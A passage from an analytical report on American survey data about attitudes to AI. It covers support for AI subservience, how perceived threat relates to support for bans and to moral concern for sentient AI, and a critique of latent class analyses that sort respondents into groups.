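| Artificial beings always count for less | Humans may use them however they want | How the person sees a subservient AI |
|---|---|---|
| Agree | Agree | A possession |
| Agree | Disagree | A servant with protections |
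| Disagree | Disagree | An employee, who takes orders but may count for as much as the boss |
| Disagree | Agree | Hard to make sense of, and possibly a careless answer |

The researchers averaged the two answers into their index of prejudice against artificial beings, which they call "substratism". The average can't identify people who hold the second view, because someone who strongly agrees that artificial beings count for less (7) and strongly disagrees that humans may use them however they want (1) scores 4, the same as someone with no opinion on either. Finding out how common each view is would require comparing the separate answers in the public dataset with the answers on subservience.

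The 82% who wanted to protect sentient AIs from people who enjoy hurting them accepted a limit on how people may use them, so if they were consistent, few of them should have agreed that humans can use artificial beings however they want. But "artificial beings" is a wider category than sentient AIs, and respondents may have pictured something more like a household appliance when they read the term.

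In the 2023 supplement, Pauketat and colleagues found that people who were more concerned about how humans treat AI also tended to trust AI more and feel more positive about it, but support for subservience wasn't clearly related to these attitudes. If most people thought that a servant can't deserve moral concern, those who wanted AI to be subservient should have shown noticeably less concern for it. The weak relationship is consistent with people wanting AI to be a servant with protections. It is also consistent with people understanding the statement about subservience in so many different ways that their answers didn't track anything else.

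People may be wrong to think that AI's servitude is compatible with protecting it from cruelty. Bales would still see a moral problem in the servitude of AI that may be conscious, even if cruelty to it were banned. But the survey results don't show that the public was confused, because they are what one would expect if many people thought about AI roughly as they think about working animals.

### How firm the 80% is

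The 80% probably reflects real support for human control. Supporters are still a majority when people with no opinion are counted as disagreeing, and a tendency to agree with every statement is unlikely to explain the result.

The word "subservient" may have reduced agreement because it is unflattering, and some respondents who wanted AI to follow instructions may have disliked the hint of servility. Later surveys used milder language and still found that very few people wanted AI in charge. AP-NORC and Quinnipiac both used random samples, so the majorities don't depend on opt-in panels. The AP-NORC result was similar in both parties.

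On the other hand, the word "subservient" could have raised agreement by making the alternative sound alarming. Respondents who rejected the statement may have felt they were voting for robots to be equal to humans or to rule them. The survey offered no middle position, such as AI as a partner that people can overrule. Respondents who pictured a household appliance had little reason to disagree. More people had no opinion on this statement than on the harm statements, which may mean that some weren't sure what "subservient" meant.

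The 80% in AIMS, the 79% in Morning Consult's poll and the "8 in 10" in AP-NORC's are similar largely by coincidence. The AIMS figure includes people who only somewhat agreed, whereas the AP-NORC figure includes only those who called human control "very" or "extremely" important. A different cut-off in either survey would have changed its result. The newer polls covered who decides and who has control, but had no questions about obedience or lower moral rank, so they can't confirm a majority for either.

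The word "subservient" alone probably did not create the majority in 2021, because people gave compatible answers to questions about parole, medical scans and lethal force that did not depend on it. The 80% is much weaker evidence that Americans want AI to follow every order or think its interests would never matter. A survey could test this by asking randomly chosen groups whether AI should "be subservient to humans", "follow human instructions even when it judges them to be wrong" or "always allow humans to switch it off". If agreement were about 80% for the first and last but far lower for the second, most people would have meant control when they agreed to subservience.

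## Who is most afraid, and how fear relates to wanting control

In the 2021 AIMS survey, the Americans who felt most threatened by AI were also the most in favor of making it subservient, as we would expect if fear is why people want subservience. The link didn't clearly reappear in a supplementary survey in 2023. Fear was much more closely linked to support for banning certain technologies.

### How the perceived threat index works

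To compare people by how afraid they are, the AIMS researchers give each person a score called the perceived threat index. It is the average of the person's answers to the three harm statements on a scale from 1 to 7, with "no opinion" counted as 4.

This scoring assumes that the step from "somewhat disagree" (3) to "somewhat agree" (5) is twice as large as any other step. Placing "no opinion" at the midpoint is also questionable, since people may choose that answer because they have never thought about AI or find the statement too vague to judge, rather than because they are torn.

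Pauketat and colleagues considered leaving these people out. They kept them because a smaller sample would have made the results less reliable, and because excluding people with no opinion might have biased the results if they differ from everyone else. That decision is reasonable, but it slightly inflates the link between fear and subservience. Someone with no opinion on anything scores 4 on both measures, which is below average, and a group that scores low on both makes the two look related. Suppose 10% of respondents were like this, and the rest averaged 4.6 on threat and 5.4 on subservience with no link between the two. With a typical spread of answers, the correlation across all respondents would still be about 0.03.

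Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2025), in *World-Making for a Future with Sentient AI*, combined the answers of all 2,401 respondents from 2021 and 2023. They report that the index had a Cronbach's alpha of 0.90. Alpha measures how consistently people answer a set of related questions, and 1 is the maximum. With three statements, an alpha of 0.90 corresponds to an average correlation of 0.75 between any two of them:

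(3 × 0.75) ÷ (1 + 2 × 0.75) = 0.90

People who agreed strongly with one harm statement usually agreed strongly with the others, so averaging the three answers gives a reliable measure of whatever the statements have in common. That could be a sense of threat, but the statements are nearly identical, and people who agree with everything would also answer them consistently.

Averaging also hides who people think will be harmed. A woman who strongly disagrees that AI may harm her (1), has no opinion about harm to her country (4) and strongly agrees that it may harm future generations (7) averages 4, the same as a man who has no opinion on any of the three.

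### Fear and support for bans

Pauketat and colleagues found that perceived threat correlated at 0.47 with support for bans in the combined data from 2021 and 2023. Correlations run from −1 to 1, where 0 means no linear relationship, and psychologists traditionally call 0.5 large.

The measure of support for bans averaged answers about banning sentient AI, AI-enhanced humans and robot-human hybrids. In 2021, more people supported banning enhanced humans (63%) and hybrids (65%) than sentient AI (58%), according to Pauketat and colleagues. Part of the correlation may therefore come from unease about altering people's bodies rather than worry about AI getting out of human control.

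Threat scores account for 22% of the variation in support for the bans (the square of the correlation). If you guessed that everyone's support was at the average, 4.6 out of 7, your typical error would be about 1.7 points. Knowing each person's threat score would cut it to about 1.5. If both measures followed a bell curve, about 66% of the more threatened half of the public would also be in the half that supports bans more strongly, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated. Fear and support for bans therefore tend to go together, but many people have one without the other.

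### Fear and subservience

Pauketat and colleagues describe the 2021 correlation between perceived threat and subservience as positive but don't discuss its size. Their sample is so large that any correlation above about 0.06 would pass the usual test of statistical significance, so this one could be tiny.

How much would the size matter? The researchers cite an analysis of preregistered psychology studies that suggests treating 0.04 as small, 0.16 as medium and 0.41 as large. The table shows what each would mean when 80% of people agree with subservience overall, again assuming bell curves:

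| Correlation | Variation accounted for | Want subservience: less threatened half | Want subservience: more threatened half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0.2% | 79% | 81% |
| 0.16 | 3% | 76% | 84% |
| 0.41 | 17% | 71% | 89% |

Even if feeling threatened by AI were strongly correlated with wanting it to be subservient, about seven in ten of the half who feel less threatened would still favour subservience. Fear may persuade some people that AI should be subservient, but it is unlikely to be the main reason most Americans think so.

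The 2023 supplement makes a large correlation between fear and support for subservience less likely. Pauketat and colleagues found that perceived threat, belief in extinction risk and support for bans were related to one another, but that support for subservience "was not clearly related" to this group of attitudes. Unlike the main survey, the supplement concentrated on the risks and safety of AI. Support for subservience was measured with a single statement, which is noisier than an average of three, and noise weakens correlations.

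### Which people feel more threatened

In the combined data for 2021 and 2023, conservatives felt somewhat more threatened than liberals (a correlation of 0.17). On average, a very conservative person would score about one point higher on the seven-point index than a very liberal one. People who often used AI or followed stories and news about it felt slightly less threatened (a correlation of −0.08). Those who did so daily would score about half a point lower, on average, than those who never did. Politics and exposure to AI each accounted for very little of the variation in perceived threat.

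People who thought that current AIs can think or feel also felt slightly less threatened (−0.15). Perhaps people who like AI are more likely to believe it has a mind.

Simple correlations can't separate the effects of overlapping characteristics. Older Americans are more religious on average, for example, so an apparent effect of religion could really be an effect of age. Regression estimates how much a score changes with one characteristic while the others stay the same. Pauketat and colleagues' regressions for the 2023 supplement found that age, gender, politics, religion and exposure to AI each significantly predicted at least five of eight attitudes. The eight included perceived threat, but also trust in AI and positive feelings towards it, so this doesn't show that each characteristic predicted fear. The regressions also weren't preregistered, which gave the researchers more freedom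 to choose among analyses.

More recent evidence comes from the third main wave, in late 2024, in which the Ipsos group scored 0.25 points higher on perceived threat than the Prolific group. Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2026), in *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes*, estimated how much of that difference came from each characteristic on which the groups differed:

| Characteristic | How the Ipsos group differed | Contribution to its higher threat score |
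|---|---|---|
| Exposure to AI | Less frequent | +39% |
| Politics | More conservative | +5% |
| Age | Slightly older | −5% |
| Income | Higher | −12% |
| Particular experiences with AI | Fewer | −60% |

A positive figure means that the characteristic helped to make the Ipsos group feel more threatened. The figure for exposure to AI was 39%, and the Ipsos group had less exposure, so frequent exposure appears to go with less fear, as it did in 2021 and 2023. But people felt more threatened if they had had more of certain experiences, such as talking to an AI, reading a book about AI ethics, discussing AI with friends or seeing someone abuse a robot. Some may have read the book or started the discussion because they were already worried.

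The percentages look large only because the gap is small; 60% of it is 0.15 points on a seven-point scale. Each percentage also depends on how much the groups differed on that characteristic, so the percentages can't be used to rank the characteristics by importance. For instance, women made up about half of both groups, so sex contributed almost nothing to the gap, and that would be true even if women were far more afraid than men.

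The link with conservatism may not have lasted. In 2025 and 2026, YouGov, EPIC and AP-NORC all found more concern among liberals or Democrats than among conservatives or Republicans. These surveys asked different questions from AIMS, so they don't show when any change happened. But they are a good reason not to use answers from 2021 and 2023 to describe fear of AI in 2026 as a conservative attitude.

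The link between age and fear seems to have been steadier. In the 2024 estimate, older people were slightly less afraid. This fits AP-NORC's finding that younger adults were more worried about the pace of AI development, though worrying about pace isn't the same as expecting harm.

### Whether fear reduces moral concern for AI

Pauketat and colleagues at the Sentience Institute, which studies both AI welfare and AI risk, suggest there may be a trade-off between the two causes. They worry that if news coverage and safety campaigns make people more afraid of AI, people may care less about how future sentient AIs are treated.

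Their main evidence is from the 2023 supplement, where people who were more afraid of AI, or more cautious about its development, tended to be less concerned about its treatment, trust it less and see less of a mind in it. They were also less likely to support a bill of rights for sentient AIs. In the combined data from the main surveys, people who felt more threatened also tended to agree less that a future full of sentient AIs would need advocacy for AI rights (−0.18), or that AI welfare would be an important issue (−0.14). But after allowing for other characteristics, they expected slightly more cruelty towards AIs then, so their lower interest in advocacy can't be explained by an expectation that AIs would be treated well.

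These links are weak, since a correlation of −0.18 accounts for about 3% of the variation, and less consistent than the researchers suggest. The supplement's report states that each wave of AIMS suggests "increasing caution is linked to decreasing moral consideration". But in 2021, Pauketat and colleagues found that caution, meaning support for the three bans, was not correlated with moral consideration of sentient AIs. Caution was related only to lower expectations that AI welfare would matter and need advocacy in future.

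The difference may arise because the supplement omits the word "sentient". A person who fears AI might feel no concern for a chatbot but still object to hurting a machine that can suffer.

If fear reduces moral concern, concern should have fallen as perceived threat rose between 2021 and 2023. Pauketat and colleagues found that support for protecting sentient AIs, and for including them in the moral circle, fell slightly, but these declines could be due to chance. Moral concern for particular kinds of AI didn't fall. It rose significantly for animal-like companion robots. It also rose for complex language algorithms, though that increase could be due to chance.

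This is a weak test, because even a real trade-off would have been hard to detect. In the combined data, each extra point of perceived threat went with a drop of about 0.13 on the five-point question about the need for advocacy. If the threat index rose by half a point between the surveys, which is probably more than it did, and the whole link was causal, the average answer on advocacy would have fallen by about 0.07. Two surveys of this size can easily differ by 0.11 by chance. The 2023 results therefore don't refute the trade-off, but they make it hard to believe that the new fear caused a collapse in concern for AI.

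Trends over time can also differ from patterns across individuals. People who saw more of a mind in AI tended to feel less threatened by it, but between 2021 and 2023, Americans on average came both to see more of a mind in AI and to feel more threatened by it. ChatGPT could have contributed to both increases.

The two groups surveyed in 2024 poorly fit the trade-off between feeling threatened by AI and having moral concern for it. The Prolific group felt less threatened than the Ipsos group but also showed less moral concern. Pauketat and colleagues found that measured characteristics explained only about 4% of the difference in moral concern. Other differences between the groups evidently mattered more than any effect of fear.

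The kind of threat may matter too. Pauketat and colleagues summarise an earlier study by Pauketat and Anthis, in which people who saw AI as a practical danger were less supportive of AI welfare policies. But a moderate sense that AI threatened what makes humans special was associated with more support for AI rights. The harm statements don't cover human uniqueness, so the perceived threat index can't distinguish between these attitudes.

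### Why the surveys can't identify the cause

The simplest explanation for the link in 2021 between fearing AI and wanting it to be subservient is that people want control over what they fear. But both attitudes could also come from a belief that humans should rank above machines. Someone who believes this might see a very capable AI as a threat to humans' position and also think it should be subservient. Or the wish for control could come first, if people who expect machines to obey are more alarmed by stories of machines that don't.

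Respondents who tend to agree with every statement could also create a correlation on their own. If one in ten respondents chose "agree" every time, and everyone else's answers were unrelated, the correlation between perceived threat and support for bans would be about 0.08. This habit can't explain much of the observed 0.47, but it could account for a good part of a weak correlation between perceived threat and wanting AI to be subservient. It can't explain the negative link between fear and moral concern in the supplement, because people who agree with everything would make that link look weaker than it is.

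The AIMS data can't show which of the other explanations is right, because each person answered once and the researchers did nothing to make anyone more or less afraid. Even if fear were unrelated to wanting AI to be subservient among people with the same view of whether humans count for more than artificial beings, that wouldn't establish a belief in human superiority as the cause, because fear could have led people to that belief. Pauketat and colleagues accept that their data don't support causal conclusions and call for experiments.

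The main survey showed the statements within each block in random order, so some respondents read that AI may be harmful before they judged whether it should be subservient, and others read it afterwards. If thinking about harm makes people want control, agreement with subservience should be higher among those who read about harm first. Researchers could test this if the survey software recorded the order, but they would only be measuring the effect of a brief reminder, which may be much smaller than the effect of lasting fear.

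## Three groups of respondents found in the 2021 answers

The correlation between perceived threat and support for subservience is one number for a whole sample. It can't show how many people want AI to serve humans without fearing it. Mendelová (2023), in *Humans, artificial intelligence and sentience*, her master's thesis in sociology at Charles University in Prague, looked at combinations of answers instead. She used latent class analysis, a statistical method that sorts people into groups by their patterns of answers, and divided the 1,232 respondents to the 2021 AIMS survey into three:

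| Group | Share | AI may harm me | AI may harm people in the USA and future generations | AI should be subservient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned for others | 41% | Mostly disagree | Somewhat agree | Somewhat agree |
| Unworried | 29% | Disagree | Disagree | Mostly agree |
| Strong agreers | 30% | Strongly agree | Strongly agree | Strongly agree |

Mendelová only numbers the groups, so the names in the table are shorthand for her descriptions. All three groups lean towards wanting AI to be subservient to humans, even the one that rejects every statement about AI harm.

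She found no significant link between the groups and any demographic trait. The AIMS researchers averaged the harm answers and combined two years of data, and they did find that conservatives felt somewhat more threatened. Sorting people into three groups discards some of the differences between them, which makes weak links like that one harder to detect.

### How latent class analysis works

The method starts from the idea that a population is a mixture of a few groups that nobody can observe directly. Members of a group don't all answer alike, but each group has its own probability of giving each answer to each statement. The software estimates these probabilities and the sizes of the groups from the answers alone. The probability that a randomly chosen person gives a particular pattern of answers is then:

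P(a₁, a₂, a₃, a₄) = Σₖ sizeₖ × Pₖ(a₁) × Pₖ(a₂) × Pₖ(a₃) × Pₖ(a₄)

Here a₁ to a₄ are the person's four answers, sizeₖ is the share of the population in group k, and Pₖ(a₁) is the probability that a member of group k gives the answer a₁. Σ means adding up the results for all groups.

Mendelová shows her estimated probabilities only in a chart, so this example combines her group sizes with invented probabilities. It also reduces the seven possible answers to two, agree and disagree.

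| Group | Size | Agrees on subservience | Agrees on harm to self | Agrees on harm to people in the USA | Agrees on harm to future generations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned for others | 0.41 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Unworried | 0.29 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Strong agreers | 0.30 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Take a woman who disagrees that AI may harm her but agrees with the other three statements. Each group contributes its size times the four probabilities:

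- Concerned for others: 0.41 × 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.142
- Unworried: 0.29 × 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.004
- Strong agreers: 0.30 × 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.022

The total is 0.168, so the model predicts that about 17% of people would answer as she did. By Bayes' rule, her chance of belonging to each group is that group's contribution divided by the total. She has an 85% chance of being concerned for others (0.142 ÷ 0.168), a 13% chance of being a strong agreer and a 2% chance of being unworried. Software that has to assign her to one group chooses the most likely one.

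Some people are much harder to assign to a group. By the same calculation, a man who agrees with all four statements has a 67% chance of being a strong agreer and a 32% chance of being concerned for others. The software would count him as a strong agreer, and would misclassify about a third of the people who answered like him.

Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if the answers are independent within each group, an assumption called local independence. Among people who are concerned for others, for example, whether someone expects harm to future generations must not help predict whether they expect harm to people in the USA. Any correlation between answers must therefore come from differences between the groups.

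That assumption is doubtful for the AIMS harm statements, which are nearly identical in form. In the example, it also implies that 8% of those concerned for others (0.4 × 0.2) would say that AI may harm them personally but not people in the USA. Few respondents should answer like that, since they live in the USA. When answers within a group are still correlated, a model with more groups may fit better even if the extra groups don't correspond to different kinds of people.

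To estimate the model, the software starts with random guesses at the probabilities. It works out everyone's chances of belonging to each group, uses those chances to improve the guesses, and repeats until the fit stops improving. It can stop at a solution that is better than similar ones but not the best overall. In *Polytomous Variable Latent Class Analysis*, the manual for one widely available program, Linzer and Lewis (2026) strongly advise running the analysis several times from different guesses, although the program runs it only once by default. Mendelová reports getting the same result six times for another set of AIMS statements, but doesn't mention repeating the analysis of these four.

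### Why three groups

The software doesn't discover the number of groups. The researcher chooses a number, and the software finds the best way to divide people into that many. Adding a group never makes the best possible fit worse, so researchers use measures that penalise complexity:

AIC = −2 × log-likelihood + 2 × parameters

BIC = −2 × log-likelihood + ln(respondents) × parameters

The log-likelihood is the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the answers people chose. The parameters are the numbers the software estimates. Lower values of AIC and BIC are better. With 1,232 respondents, BIC adds about 7.1 points for each parameter, while AIC adds only 2 and tends to favour too many groups.

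A fourth group would add 25 parameters to the model of the four AIMS statements, one for the group's size and six for the answer probabilities on each statement. Each statement has seven possible answers, but the first six probabilities determine the seventh. Four groups would therefore have a better BIC than three only if the log-likelihood rose by more than 89 points (25 × 7.1 ÷ 2).

Mendelová describes the usual procedure of fitting one group, then two, then three, and comparing the results, but she publishes figures only for three groups. She analysed six sets of AIMS statements and wanted the same number of groups in each so that she could link them afterwards. She judged that three was the best number overall, based on fit and ease of interpretation.

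Her BIC of 16,297 for the harm and subservience statements can't show that three was the best number of groups, because a BIC can only be judged against the BIC of another model for the same data. Sorgente, Caliciuri and colleagues (2025) examined 313 analyses in *A systematic review of latent class analysis in psychology* and found that 86% of those reporting any measures of quality gave them for the rejected models as well as the chosen one.

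A single group would certainly have fitted badly, because it would imply that the four answers were unrelated, and people who agreed with one harm statement usually agreed with the others. But two or four groups might have fitted better than three.

A fourth group might have consisted of people with no opinion. Mendelová found such groups, made up of 17% and 18% of respondents, for two other sets of statements. Fewer people had no opinion on the harm statements, about 11% on average, but they don't clearly fit into any of her three groups.

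### What the published figures reveal about the model

The AIC and BIC do make it possible to check how Mendelová treated people with no opinion. Both contain the same log-likelihood, so it cancels out when one is subtracted from the other:

(16,297 − 15,918) ÷ (ln 1,232 − 2) = 379 ÷ 5.116 ≈ 74 parameters

A model with three groups, four statements and seven possible answers has exactly that number of parameters, 74. They are 72 answer probabilities (3 × 4 × 6) and two group sizes, since the seventh answer's probability and the third group's size follow from the others. With only the six levels of agreement and disagreement, the model would have had 62 parameters, so she kept "no opinion" as a separate answer.

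Unlike the perceived threat index, that choice doesn't place "no opinion" at the midpoint. Mendelová used snowRMM, an add-on for the statistics program jamovi. Seol, who developed the add-on, wrote in *LCA*, a thread on jamovi's user forum, that it runs Linzer and Lewis's program, poLCA. According to Linzer and Lewis, poLCA treats answers as unordered categories. This means "no opinion" doesn't need a place on the scale, but the analysis also doesn't use the fact that "agree" lies between "somewhat agree" and "strongly agree".

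The program has no setting for survey weights either, so the 41%, 29% and 30% describe the people who took part. The shares among American adults could be somewhat different.

Mendelová also reports an "entropy" of 6.45. In latent class analysis, entropy usually measures how confidently the model assigns people to groups. It runs from 0 (no better than guessing) to 1 (certainty), and many guides recommend at least 0.8, so 6.45 is impossible on that scale. She notes that her entropy values are unstandardised, but they aren't simply the usual measure in different units.

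Linzer and Lewis define poLCA's entropy as a measure of how widely the answers are spread over all the possible patterns:

H = −Σ p × ln(p)

Here p is the model's probability of one pattern, and the sum covers every pattern. Four statements with seven possible answers each have 2,401 patterns (7⁴). Entropy is highest when all patterns are equally likely, at ln 2,401, or 7.78, so a value of 6.45 is possible.

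The log-likelihood supports this reading. It works out at −7,885, or −6.40 per respondent. If a model describes the data well, the entropy of its patterns should be close to 6.40, and 6.45 is. The same calculation also comes close to the "entropy" in each of the other six analyses in the thesis.

Another clue is that Mendelová split up her longer sets of statements because her computer couldn't calculate entropy for more than six at a time. The usual measure takes little computation because it uses only each person's chances of belonging to the three groups. But poLCA's measure uses every possible pattern of answers, and twelve statements have almost 14 billion patterns.

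The entropy of 6.45 measures how varied the answers were, not how clearly people fall into one group or another. People spread evenly over about 630 different answer patterns (e^6.45) would give the same entropy, so three short descriptions leave out a great deal.

### Three kinds of people or three points on a scale

If everyone had answered exactly as their group's description suggests, the survey's overall results would have been very different:

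| Statement | Agreement implied by the group descriptions | Actual agreement among all respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Harm to me personally | 30% | about 45% |
| Harm to people in the USA | 71% | about 57% |
| Harm to future generations | 71% | about 63% |
| Should be subservient | 100% | about 69% |

The group descriptions imply a 41-point gap between expected harm to oneself and to people in the USA, but the actual gap was about 12 points. The 41% figure therefore greatly overstates the share of Americans who fear for others but not for themselves. At least 15% of respondents agreed that AI may harm them but were not strong agreers, and many of them were probably in the group described as concerned for others.

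The groups may also not be separate kinds of people. Suppose worry about AI ranges smoothly from none to extreme, with no natural divisions. Software set to find three groups will still produce three, made up of people with low, medium and high worry. Sorgente and colleagues call this the "salsa effect", after jars labelled mild, medium and hot. None of the 313 analyses they reviewed mentioned checking for it. *Adolescent multiple risk behaviours cluster by number of risks rather than distinct risk profiles* gives an example from British teenagers, whose groups differed in how many risky behaviours they had rather than which ones.

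On the three harm statements, the AIMS groups look like low, medium and high levels of worry. The group concerned for others may be moderately worried rather than especially concerned for other people. Its members expect harm to others but not to themselves, and fewer people agreed with the statement about personal harm than with the other two, so it apparently takes more worry to agree with it. In the same way, an average student gets the easy questions in a test right and the hardest one wrong.

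Four statements is also a small number for this kind of analysis. Sorgente and colleagues pass on advice to use more than five where possible, and 89% of the analyses they reviewed did. Because three of the four AIMS statements are almost the same, the groups could mostly divide respondents by their scores on the perceived threat index.

Anyone who strongly agrees with whatever they read will end up among the strong agreers, along with people who are truly alarmed. A statement that AI is harmless would have helped to tell the two apart, but the survey didn't include one.

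Mendelová also sorted the same respondents by their answers to six statements about bans, for example on developing sentient AI and AI-enhanced humans. One group both agreed and disagreed with the statements, another had no opinion on any of them, and the third gave extreme answers in both directions. These groups seem to differ in how people use the answer scale rather than in what they think about bans, which suggests that such answering habits matter. She concluded that the statements didn't divide people into meaningful groups.

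The same habits could separate the strong agreers from the people concerned for others. Two respondents might be equally uneasy about AI, but one ticks "strongly agree" and the other "somewhat agree". The program treats those as different answers, so it could easily put the two people in different groups. The 30% is therefore a poor estimate of how many respondents felt strongly threatened.

Members of the unworried group rejected three statements and accepted the fourth, so they must have paid some attention to what the statements meant rather than agreeing out of habit. The overall percentages also show that many people held this combination of views, so the group isn't just a product of the method. At least 24% of respondents wanted AI to be subservient without agreeing that it may harm them personally (69 − 45), and at least 6% wanted subservience without agreeing that AI may harm future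 generations (69 − 63).

The best interpretation of the unworried group is that people who don't fear AI mostly want it to be subservient, as most people do. They need not be a special type of person, because even if views on subservience had nothing to do with fear, sorting people by fear alone would produce three groups that each had a large majority for subservience. This fits the earlier finding that fear is unlikely to be the main reason most people want AI to be subservient.

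### Grouping people by their groups

Mendelová wanted to know whether people's views on harm went with their views on protecting AI, animals and the environment. Analysing all the statements together was too much for her computer. Instead, she recorded which group each person belonged to in each set of statements, and ran a new latent class analysis on those memberships. She left out the set about bans because the model fitted better without it. The new analysis again had three groups:

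| Group | Share | Groups its members mostly came from on harm and subservience | Age | Own advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older | 38% | Unworried and strong agreers | 51% over 60 | 16% |
| Younger | 33% | Concerned for others and unworried | 40% under 40 | 32% |
| Experienced with AI | 28% | Unworried, but a third were strong agreers | 46% aged 31 to 50 | 42% |

People's memberships in the different sets were clearly related. Given the sizes of the original groups, unrelated memberships would have produced a BIC of roughly 12,700, much worse than the 11,321 that Mendelová reports. But answering habits could again explain part of the relationship, since someone who often chooses "no opinion" will tend to be grouped with others who do, whatever the topic.

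The new groups are much harder to interpret than the original ones. The older group combines people who deny that AI may be harmful with people who strongly agree that it may be. Mendelová calls this group "very contradictory" and says its members tend to be much more scared of AI than the others, although many of them came from the unworried group.

One weakness of the new analysis is that it treats each person's group membership as certain. In the invented example, it would count the man who agreed with all four statements as a strong agreer and ignore his 32% chance of being in another group. If the software placed people correctly 85% of the time in each of the five sets of statements, and its errors were unrelated, it would place only 44% of people correctly in all five (0.85⁵). A contributor to *What is a good value of entropy*, a discussion on the forum of the statistics program Mplus,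 warns against using people's likeliest groups in further analysis when the usual kind of entropy is much below 0.8. The thesis reports a different kind, so it is unclear whether the warning applies here.

The published results also contradict each other. Mendelová writes that the group experienced with AI matches almost perfectly the group that most strongly supported welfare standards, legal rights and other protections for sentient AI. The strong supporters were 24% of respondents and 17% of them owned advanced AI, so owners in that group were about 4% of all respondents. The experienced group was 28% of respondents and 42% of them owned advanced AI, so owners in that group were about 12% of all respondents. Even if the experienced group included every strong supporter and all its other members owned advanced AI, its owners would be only about 8% of all respondents, not 12%.

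The group numbers may have been mixed up. The software starts from random guesses, so group 1 in one run can be group 3 in the next. If the numbers in Mendelová's charts didn't match those in her saved data, she would have linked some opinions to the wrong people's ages and experience. A mix-up could explain why the group most supportive of protecting AI supposedly had the fewest owners, even though owners were much more supportive than non-owners when she compared them directly. It could also explain why the older group looks so contradictory.

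Such a mistake wouldn't affect the descriptions of the three original groups, which come straight from one chart. It also wouldn't affect the finding that those groups had no link to demographic traits, because a test for such a link gives the same result however the groups are numbered. But it would undermine Mendelová's advice on how to talk to each of the new groups about AI welfare, such as explaining to the older group the benefits of protecting AI. Her general advice to use a neutral tone and avoid promoting fear doesn't depend on the groups.

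### Repeating the analysis with the 2023 answers

The 2021 and 2023 answers are both public, so other researchers could check the three-group result. They should reanalyse the 2021 data with one to six groups, using survey weights and many random starts, and publish the BIC for each number. They should also fit a model without groups, in which people differ only in their level of worry. If that model had a lower BIC than the models with groups, there would be little reason to divide people into three kinds.

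The next step would be to apply the 2021 groups to the 2023 respondents. Sorgente and colleagues recommend keeping the estimates from the first dataset and checking how well they fit the second. Only 16 of the 313 analyses they reviewed tested their groups on other data or on another part of the same sample. For AIMS, researchers should keep each group's answer probabilities but let the group sizes change, since more people agreed with the harm statements in 2023.

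Changes in the groups' sizes alone might explain that rise. With the invented probabilities used above, moving 8% of respondents from the unworried group to the strong agreers would raise agreement by 6.4 points for personal harm (the actual rise was 8.0), 6.4 for people in the USA (actual 5.9) and 5.6 for future generations (actual 5.5).

To check whether the groups themselves had changed, researchers could then re-estimate all 72 answer probabilities from the 1,169 answers of 2023. The new estimates would have a better BIC only if they improved the log-likelihood by more than about 254 points (72 × ln 1,169 ÷ 2). If they did, the 2021 groups would not describe people in 2023 well, even if three were again the best number of groups.

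A replication should also include more statements. For example, the two on moral rank and use could show whether unworried people see AI as a possession or as a servant with protections. Researchers comparing the groups by age or politics should use a method that accounts for each person's probability of belonging to each group, rather than treating their most likely group as certain.

Finally, the researchers could count how often each respondent chose "strongly agree" for statements on other topics, such as animal welfare and the environment, and adjust for that habit when grouping people by their views on AI. If the strong agreers then largely merged with the people concerned for others, the two groups would differ mostly in how emphatically they answer.

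## How other surveys divide the public

About 30% of respondents to the 2021 AIMS survey fell into a group that strongly agreed with every statement about AI harm. If surveys with other questions also found a highly alarmed group of about that size, that would be evidence that the group is a real part of the public rather than a product of four similar statements.

Several researchers who have looked for such groups took their model from climate research. In 2009, Anthony Leiserowitz and colleagues at Yale and George Mason University published *Global Warming's Six Americas*, which sorted Americans into the Alarmed, Concerned, Cautious, Disengaged, Doubtful and Dismissive. The groups differ in what people believe about climate change, how risky they think it is and which policies they support. The researchers wanted to help fit messages to each group, since a message that persuades the Cautious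 may only irritate the Dismissive. Five of the groups run from most to least worried, but the Disengaged don't fit that order because they have given the subject little thought.

### Groups based on risks and benefits

An early version for AI came from Bao, Krause and colleagues (2022), in *Whose AI?* They applied latent class analysis to a nationally representative survey of 2,700 Americans. The answers date from 2020, so the results are now mainly of historical interest. Rafe, Baitullah and Das (2026), in *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception*, give the sizes of the five groups:

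- **Negative (33.3%)** saw more risks than benefits.
- **Ambivalent (28.5%)** saw high risks and high benefits.
- **Tepid (24.0%)** saw slightly more benefits than risks.
- **Ambiguous (7.5%)** saw moderate risks and moderate benefits.
- **Indifferent (6.6%)** saw few of either.

The AIMS harm statements couldn't have separated the first two groups. Someone who expects AI to cure diseases but also cause terrible accidents could agree that it may be harmful just as strongly as someone who expects only the accidents. The people who strongly agreed in AIMS may therefore include some with high hopes for AI.

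### Groups based on concern

Rafe and his co-authors, civil engineers at Texas State University, used a larger and more recent survey, the one Pew Research Center conducted in August 2024. They analysed the 5,255 adults who had answered all nine of the questions they chose. Six questions asked how concerned people were about particular risks: biased decisions, impersonation, misuse of personal information, inaccurate information, weaker human connection and job losses. The other three asked whether people were more excited or concerned about AI, whether they trusted it with important decisions, and whether regulation would go too far or not far enough. Rafe and colleagues settled on four groups:

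| Group | Share | Usual answer on the six risks | Distrust AI with important decisions | Think regulation doesn't go far enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme Alarm | 29.1% | Extremely concerned | 79% | 67% |
| Concerned Pragmatists | 42.8% | Very concerned | 68% | 65% |
| Moderate Skeptics | 17.5% | Somewhat concerned | 46% | 44% |
| AI Ambivalent | 10.6% | No single answer, but 46–63% not too or not at all concerned | – | – |

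The AI Ambivalent were the least concerned group, and 44% of them were more excited than concerned about AI.

The choice of four groups was partly a judgement. BIC improved with every group the researchers added, falling from 114,064 for one group to 97,584 for seven, the most they tried. On BIC alone, they would have chosen seven. They rejected five because the smallest group would have contained only 1.5% of respondents, and they preferred four because the improvement slowed after that. The third group lowered BIC by 3,598 points, the fourth by 1,128 and the fifth by about 690. The improvement slowed much more sharply after three groups than after four, so the same reasoning could have led them to stop at three.

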